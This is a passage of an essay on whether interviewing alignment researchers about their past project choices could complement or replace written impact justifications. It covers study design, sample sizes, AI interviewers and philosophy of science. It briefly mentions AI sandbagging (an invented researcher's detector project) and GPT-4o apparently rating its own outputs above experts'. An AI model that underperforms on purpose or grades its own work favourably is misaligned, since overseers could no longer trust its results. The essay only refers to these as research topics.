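A recent experiment on maths tutoring has a similar design. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked five groups of 85 to 99 people with no experience of tutoring maths to reply to children's mistakes. One group had no guidance, and another had three steps that earlier researchers had drawn from cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors. The other three had guidance written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For two of these, the guidance was based on 320 real tutoring conversations, each with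 a novice's reply and an expert's, and one of the two was limited to three steps.

Without guidance, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. With the steps from the interviews, the gap was 0.43. With guidance that the model based on the conversations and wrote in a free format, the gap disappeared (−0.09), but with the three-step version of that guidance it was 0.46.

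This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to interview experts, but the scoring method weakens it a little. GPT-4o also graded the replies, and it rated its own replies, written with its best guidance, above those of the expert teachers. The grades may partly reflect a stylistic bias in GPT-4o, although Cho and colleagues checked the grading criteria with human tutors and repeated the analysis with other models. Predicting a researcher's choices avoids this problem because the right answer is whatever the researcher chose.

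The tutoring result is a good reason to add a fourth group of readers, who receive a summary that an AI model has written from the researcher's past proposals and decisions, without an interview. Few researchers have close to 320 documented choices, so the model may do worse here. If its summary worked as well as the cue table, the interviews would be hard to justify.

### How many choices the test needs

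Suppose readers with the cue table predict 65% of choices correctly. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To tell 65% from a chance level of 50%, the number of choices needed is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² ÷ (0.65 − 0.5)²

n = (0.980 + 0.401)² ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 85

Comparing the readers with another group takes more choices, because the other group's score is also uncertain. If that group really is at 50%, the number per group is:

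n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.575 × 0.425) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ (0.65 − 0.5)²

n = (1.370 + 0.580)² ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170

Here 0.575 is the average of the two accuracies. All the groups can predict the same 170 choices, as long as each group has its own readers. Using the same choices should, if anything, make the comparison more sensitive, because some choices are hard for everyone to predict.

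The test is much worse at distinguishing two documents that both help a little. If readers are right 58% of the time with the impact justification and 65% of the time with the cue table, detecting the difference would take about 760 choices per group. A study of realistic size can therefore show that the cue table is better than no document, but it can show that the table is better than the justification only if the justification is nearly useless for prediction.

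These numbers also hold only if the choices are independent. If ten readers predict the same choice by Dana, it still counts as one choice. Her ten choices aren't fully independent either, because her table may be unusually good or bad. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per researcher and ρ is how strongly the results for one researcher resemble each other. With ten choices each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so the study needs about 247 choices instead of 170, or 25 researchers instead of 17.

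### The hours

These estimates are for one researcher and three groups of readers:

| Work | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding notes, two interviews of two hours each, checking the table | Researcher | 6 |
| Making ten choices and writing the justification | Researcher | 4 |
| Reading the notes and interviewing | Interviewer | 8 |
| Building the timelines and cue table | Analyst | 16 |
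| Coding the transcripts separately and comparing results | Second analyst | 8 |
| Predicting the choices | Three readers, one per group | 6 |
| Total | | 48 |

A study of 17 researchers would take about 820 hours, and one of 25 would take 1,200. Analysis takes less time than in a standard critical decision study because the three cases share one table. The ten hours needed from each researcher may be the hardest to get.

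A pilot could use nine researchers and only the readers with cue tables. It would need about 380 hours and produce 90 choices, enough to tell 65% from chance if the choices are close to independent. But it couldn't show that the tables helped, since readers without them might have done just as well.

### Letting an AI system do the interviews

Interviewing and analysis make up two thirds of those hours, so handing them to an AI system could save much of the time. Recent studies show that AI systems can hold interviews that people like, but not yet that they can draw out tacit knowledge.

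Anthropic (2025) used its Claude model to interview 1,250 people, including 125 scientists, about how they use AI at work. The system, Anthropic Interviewer, drafted questions for human researchers to edit, interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, and helped to analyse the transcripts. Of the participants, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. These ratings are encouraging for recruitment, but they don't show whether participants said anything new.

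Anthropic also compared the answers with data on how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly works with them instead of doing tasks for them, but only 47% of the tasks in actual conversations fitted that description. The two samples contained different people, so the gap doesn't measure how inaccurate the interviews were. It is still a good reason to compare a researcher's account with dated messages, whoever does the interviewing.

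One microbiologist told the system about a bacterial strain that needs different steps when the cells reach specific colours, which "have to be seen to be understood". Cognitive task analysis looks for this kind of cue, and a human interviewer at the bench could have asked to see the colours.

Only a few studies compare AI interviewers with human ones. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 40 university students to a trained human interviewer or an AI one for an interview about how they seek help with their studies. Raters gave both groups' answers the same average score for relevance (4.9 out of 5), but answers to the human interviewers scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 against 3.5). That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a trial of 40 people could easily miss a moderate one, and a critical decision interview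 aims to get specific answers. On the other hand, the trial used a small model far weaker than the best current ones.

*LLMREI* (2025) tests how well AI interviewers find out what a client needs from a piece of software. One version drew out every requirement at least once across its interviews, though not necessarily all of them in any single interview. This test is stronger than a satisfaction rating because it counts the requirements the interviewer missed.

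Nobody has a complete list of what an alignment researcher knows, but a study could still check interviewers against a partial record. The organisers could withhold some of the researcher's dated messages from the interviewers and count how many of the events in them each interviewer uncovers.

AI interviewers may also be pursuing the wrong goal. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built a system that simulates possible next questions and picks those expected to make the interview most useful. They define usefulness as:

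U = αC + γE − βL

C is how well the interview covers the planned topics, E is how well it covers relevant themes the interviewee raises, and L is its length. The other letters are weights that researchers can set. In a study with 70 people from seven professions, participants rated SparkMe's interviews above those of another AI system.

The formula suits a survey of opinions, but it has no term for accuracy, or for whether an answer is a memory or a theory made up on the spot. It also penalises length, while a critical decision interviewer deliberately spends two hours going over the same few days.

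A good interviewer must also notice when an expert's answer hides a judgment, as the answer Koh and colleagues recorded did. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) points out that AI interviewers adapt to the conversation but rarely track how much expertise the person has shown.

There is less evidence about using AI to analyse critical decision interviews. Cervera (2026), in *Expert Mind*, proposes having a model sort interviews with experts into facts, decision rules, warning signs and lessons, with the expert checking each item, but has no results yet. A team could test this with little effort by having a model code transcripts that two people have already coded, then checking whether the model's codes match each person's as closely as the two people's codes match each other.

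For a first study, it seems best to have people do the interviews and let a model draft the timelines from the notes. The model should run on the team's own computers, because the notes will contain unpublished ideas. An AI system could then interview some of the same researchers about different projects. If readers predict choices as well from the AI system's cue tables as from those based on the human interviews, later studies could do without the human interviewer.

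## Could an interview record replace a written case for impact?

A cue record, meaning the timelines and cue tables from an interview, mostly can't replace an impact justification. It describes how one person chooses, not whether the work would make a given outcome more likely if it succeeded. But people sometimes ask for an impact justification when they want to know something about the researcher, such as whether she will notice that a project is failing. The interview is probably better for that.

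### The case for asking

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) contains the most thorough version of the request, a sheet of 15 questions for researchers to fill in about a safety paper. Seven need written answers and eight have tick boxes. Researchers explain how the work would reduce existential risk, the risk of permanently cutting off humanity's long-term potential, and the instructions suggest adding likely objections and what would change the researcher's mind. One box is for approaches that make AI systems less capable or less profitable, since companies may not adopt those unless regulation forces them to. Another question covers how the work could make things worse, for example by speeding up AI progress.

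These questions are good for finding weak steps. Someone can spend a year on a method that works and never wonder whether any company would pay to use it, because nothing in the daily work prompts them to.

Written cases also let outsiders compare agendas. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate 12 research problems from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Honest AI gets three, three and two, and transparency gets three, one and one. They call these rough estimates, but a reader who thinks transparency is more tractable can dispute that specific rating. Critch (2020) had earlier examined 29 research directions in a common format in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. He explained each with a scenario and described the method as "very far from maturity".

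Asking for a written case for impact can also catch work that is unlikely to be useful. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, report growing concern that much interpretability research has had little practical effect, and want to judge it by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, rejects nearly all the usual arguments for that research. He thinks it is too easy to say that an agenda will help without working out how.

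More than a year later, he graded his own claims. He was over 90% confident that he had been right to say interpretability is a poor predictor of future AI systems. He gave less than a 10% chance that he had been right to say the world was too uncoordinated for public interpretability research. He was unsure whether using interpretability to check models for deception was "out of reach". He may have graded himself generously, but nobody could have graded the claims if they hadn't been specific. This is the best argument I have found for writing the case down.

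### The case against

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Charbel-Raphaël that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. Ngo also objected to arguments like "I don't see how this would help", since people won't see how until somebody invents the technique. If he is right, asking for a written case for impact favours projects whose benefits are easy to describe in advance.

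Charbel-Raphaël answered that this "proves too much", and he has a point. The same defence could be used to defend any project, and people remember the example of electricity because it worked out. Ngo's own case for interpretability, that it is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, is a short impact justification, so the disagreement is over how detailed the justification has to be.

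Ngo has since proposed an approach that needs fewer stories about impact. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he argues that it is very hard to sort research by its effects, and that alignment researchers don't agree on which effects are good. He would favour work that both deals with the worst things a model might do and tries to understand what goes on inside the model. This still depends on an argument about impact, but one argument covers a whole class of projects, so individual researchers have less reason to invent their own. The drawback is that an error in the general argument would mislead everybody at once.

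Hendrycks and Mazeika share some of these worries. They warn against requiring a direct link between a piece of research and a particular disaster, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture. So their sheet has a separate question about indirect effects. That helps, although "improves safety culture" is also an answer almost anyone could give.

Asking for a case for impact can also produce reasons that had nothing to do with the choice. From 2009, Britain's research councils asked applicants for a two-page plan for impact outside universities and a summary of up to 4,000 characters, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Applicants often left the plan until the end, according to the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean*. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization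 of research impact* (2017) draws on interviews with 50 academics in Britain and Australia about such statements. Some described theirs as "made up stories". A British professor said of one such claim, "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes", according to The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*.

The British funder dropped the separate statements in March 2020. *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela, 2020) quotes a memo in which the funder said that in most cases they had not led to better funding decisions. The funder also credited them with changing the research culture, and in *What to include in your application*, UKRI still tells applicants to consider impact. Many of the academics who complained worked in fields like literary theory, which don't aim at social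 benefit. Alignment researchers mostly do want their work to make AI safer, so fewer of them would feel that they were lying, although they also compete for money.

Requiring a written case for impact hurts early work most. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's complaint that people want a guarantee before they will pursue an idea, when only pursuing it could provide one. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren's theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was worth investigating even when most research favoured excess acid as the cause.

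One partial solution is to argue that a project will be informative whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of the search for the Higgs boson. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether they found the particle or ruled it out. Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela suggest a similar approach to social impact, asking how far a project's early choices, such as starting from a user's question and gathering data with users, commit it to producing knowledge that people can use. A reviewer can check those choices in the proposal without predicting anything.

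### Claims about the world and claims about a person

Dana, the invented researcher who dropped her sandbagging project, could make all three of these statements in one conversation:

| Statement | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbagging detector would let developers trust their safety tests | The world | Developers can get the same assurance more cheaply without one |
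| When a result looks too good, I read the transcripts before trying a bigger model | How Dana chooses | She repeatedly goes straight to the bigger model |
| I chose sandbagging because a detector would let developers trust their tests | How Dana chose | Her messages from that week show that she started for another reason |

The third statement is the problem because it sounds like an impact justification, and a listener who is convinced by the first statement will probably accept the third too. But the first could be true even if Dana hadn't thought of it until she applied for a grant.

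This also means that insincerity does more damage to a cue record than to a written argument. A funder can check an argument about sandbagging detectors whether or not Dana believes it, but an insincere cue record is worthless because it describes only Dana.

### Does the philosophy of science settle it?

As Aufrecht (2010) explains in *Values in Science*, Hans Reichenbach distinguished in 1938 between the context of discovery, which is how scientists actually develop a theory, and the context of justification, which is a rational reconstruction of it. Perez woke up one morning with an idea for a test question, and that has no bearing on whether the question works. On this view, a cue record belongs to discovery and is a matter for psychologists, while funders should read only the justification.

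But choosing a project doesn't fit in either context. Fischer points out that a scientist needs reasons for pursuing an idea before there are any results, and that these reasons can be good or bad. Larry Laudan proposed a separate "context of pursuit" in 1977 to cover such choices. A scientist can sensibly pursue a theory, meaning work on it, without believing it.

Duerr and Fischer note that analogies and rules of thumb can be good reasons for working on a theory, even though they are too weak to establish it. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system and used the comparison to decide what to investigate next. Similarly, one of Dana's cues is that a model's odd answer persists through five rewordings of the question. This proves little about the model, but it is a decent reason to spend a week investigating. So an interview can uncover a modest justification, which is enough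 for a decision this small.

It will also uncover reasons that aren't proper grounds for choosing a theory. Fischer discusses philosopher Will Fleisher's example of Sammy, a scientist choosing between two labs with equally viable theories. She prefers the one near a sandwich shop because she gets more done when she eats sandwiches. This would advance science slightly, but Fleisher thinks the effect is too weak to count as a proper reason for choosing a theory. Fischer adds that a large practical advantage would count, though as a reason to prefer the lab and its resources, not the theory itself. A cue record will contain many reasons like Sammy's, and whoever reads it has to separate them from the proper ones.

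Fischer takes a more useful distinction for this purpose from Šešelja and colleagues, between what is worth pursuing for a research community and for one person with particular skills and equipment. Most of the cues in an interview concern the individual, whereas an impact justification mostly concerns the community.

Duerr and Fischer's economic approach shows how the two might combine. They compare projects by weighing cost against expected gain, which depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the project is to reach them. They doubt that anyone can usually put numbers on this, but invented ones make the point. Suppose two agendas cost the same. Success would be worth 100 units for agenda A and 20 for agenda B, and the chances of success are 5% and 50%:

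A: 0.05 × 100 = 5

B: 0.50 × 20 = 10

The values of 100 and 20 have to come from an argument about impact. A cue record might improve the estimates of 5% and 50%, if the researcher's cues track what is feasible. With these numbers, B looks twice as good as A, with an expected value of 10 against 5. But if A's value of 100 is ten times too low, its expected value is 50, and no amount of interviewing would have revealed the mistake. Errors of that size are quite possible in alignment, where people disagree about whether whole agendas matter at all.

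### A funder choosing between agendas

A cue record would help a funder decide whether to back an applicant whose agenda they doubt. It would show what has made her drop projects in the past, how long that took, and whether she has ever changed course because of a result she didn't like. Few proposals contain this information, since applicants have an incentive to present their past as a series of good decisions.

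The funder would still not know which agenda matters more, because two people with equally good habits can work on agendas of very different value. A cue record also leaves out harm. Ngo gives the example of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which made the models more obedient and also more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask about such side effects directly in their sheet. The interviewer deliberately avoids the subject of impact, so the record would include side effects only if the researcher happened to mention them.

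How much weight the funder should give a written case is a separate question. Fischer describes the philosopher Jamie Shaw's review of studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, measured by citations, for example. The scores predicted success to some extent for up to about five years, but not beyond that. Shaw concludes that for research without a practical deadline, choosing between proposals is "a matter of taste", meaning that there is no reasoned choice to make. Fischer thinks this goes too far, because even basic research has deadlines. For instance, if nobody builds a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no experiments to train on.

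Shaw's evidence is still a good reason to discount confident stories about what an agenda will achieve in ten years. But nobody has tested whether cue records predict success over any period, so the evidence doesn't justify trusting them instead.

### A colleague deciding whether to join

The record is more directly useful to a colleague. Someone considering a six-month project with Dana would learn that she opens the transcripts when a result looks too good, and that she may drop the work within days if the effect turns out to be an artefact. Some would welcome this, while others would prefer someone more persistent. The colleague could also see where their judgment differs from hers. If they would have kept going at 61% accuracy, the two could argue about it before starting.

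The colleague mostly lacks information about the project and about themselves. A cue record from three earlier projects may not apply to a new one on a different topic. DiMarco and Khalifa, whose framework Fischer describes, hold that an important question creates an obligation only for scientists who can answer it. The colleague can't tell from Dana's record whether they have that capability. A colleague who cares about safety will still want to hear, in a few sentences, what the work is for.

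### A researcher checking their own habits

The researcher probably has the most to gain and the least reason to mislead anyone. Looking at three timelines side by side, she might find that every project she started came from the same collaborator, or that she only drops projects when a better one turns up. She may not have known either of these things, and she wouldn't have learned them from writing an impact justification, because it would have been about the project rather than about her.

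She would not learn whether her habits are good, because the most important outcomes take a long time to appear. She could still get some feedback by comparing her cues with what happened to each project in its first year.

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) gives another reason for a researcher to look beyond impact. MIRI, a research institute for the theory of AI agents, says that concern about AI risk is the main motive for its research. But it warns that people who think only about practical impact are tempted to rely on shaky premises, because these make a question feel settled early. Curiosity draws attention to whatever still seems confusing. If a researcher's timeline shows that she stopped being confused at about the time she wrote the grant proposal, she may want to check the proposal for shaky premises.

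### What if the choices follow fashion?

The interviews may embarrass researchers by showing that they choose work because it is easy, fashionable or familiar. There is some reason to expect this. In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an organiser of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, says many participants chose interpretability for their final projects because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it and it seemed a good way to build their skills. Charbel-Raphaël admits that he "shamefully" teaches interpretability early in his own course because it grabs students' attention.

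For a trainee, familiarity is a sensible reason to choose a project. Ease can be a good reason for experienced people too. Fischer notes that a fast-moving field tends to keep producing new problems, some of them easy. A project chosen for a silly reason may still be excellent, which is the part of Reichenbach's distinction that still holds.

Cue records seem to me more useful for finding patterns across many researchers than for judging any one person. Suppose thirty researchers join one agenda, and each writes a sound justification for it. A funder who reads all thirty will find nothing wrong. But if their cue records all begin with "my supervisor was already working on it", the funder would learn that the field may be crowded for reasons unrelated to its importance. Ngo, who defends interpretability, agrees that junior researchers were probably putting too much of their effort into it.

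### Learning to give impressive cues

If funding depended on cue records, researchers would learn what a good one looks like. They would report that they always run a control first, and leave out that the idea came from a famous colleague. The British impact statements are the closest evidence of what happens when funding depends on such accounts, and they are discouraging.

An interview is somewhat harder to fake than a written statement, because the researcher has to describe particular days and the interviewer can check the account against dated messages. But the researcher chooses which messages to hand over, and researchers who expect an interview may start writing messages for the interviewer to find.

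The prediction test described earlier protects against false cues less well than it seems to. A false cue should make readers predict a researcher's choices badly, but she can easily pick the proposals that match her table. Her real projects are much harder to fake. If she actually starts running controls first to live up to her record, that would be an improvement.

The simplest protection against gaming is to keep interview records out of funding decisions, at least until someone has tried to game them and measured how well it works. A team could ask half of a group of researchers to make the best impression they can, then see whether interviewers can tell which half. Until then, a funder could let applicants submit a record voluntarily, although the other applicants would soon feel obliged to do the same.

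### Who writes the record?

An interviewer who wants to help can end up supplying the expert's justification. Dana says that 96% looked too easy. The interviewer asks, "So you were concerned about the validity of the measurement?" Dana agrees, and the table now contains a methodological principle she never stated. Koh and colleagues' interviewer constantly rephrased the experts' answers, and so had many chances to make this mistake.

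Interviewers are most tempted to fill in a missing reason when the question is about impact. MIRI complains that people link each of its research problems directly to a particular way in which AI could go wrong, and says that in most cases it intends no such link. It had to explain that it doesn't expect anyone to build AI systems in second-order logic, a formal language that some of its research uses. An interviewer with an empty column headed "why it matters" would probably have assumed the same kind of link.

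So the table shouldn't have such a column. The analyst can also put the researcher's own words in quotation marks and label everything else as the analyst's wording, which makes the document uglier but more honest. A researcher who wants to add a case for impact can write it separately and sign it.

### Thirty hours or one page

By the previous section's estimates, a cue record for one researcher takes about 30 hours in all, while a one-page impact justification might take three. For a funder with a hundred applicants, the cue records would take 3,000 hours and the written justifications 300, so interviewing everyone is not feasible. Interviewing only a shortlist of five would take 150 hours, which could be reasonable for grants that pay for several years of work.

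A written case for impact now takes little effort to produce, partly because an AI model can write a fluent one for almost any project. Reviewers therefore learn very little about an applicant from a well-written case. The argument is still worth checking, but checking it now takes more time than writing it.

Researchers who only want to examine their own habits don't need most of the 30 hours. Two colleagues could interview each other about the last project they dropped, with their old messages open and without making a table at the end. Each interview would last two hours, taking four hours of each person's time. The notes would be too rough to show a funder, so the colleagues would have little reason to make them look good.
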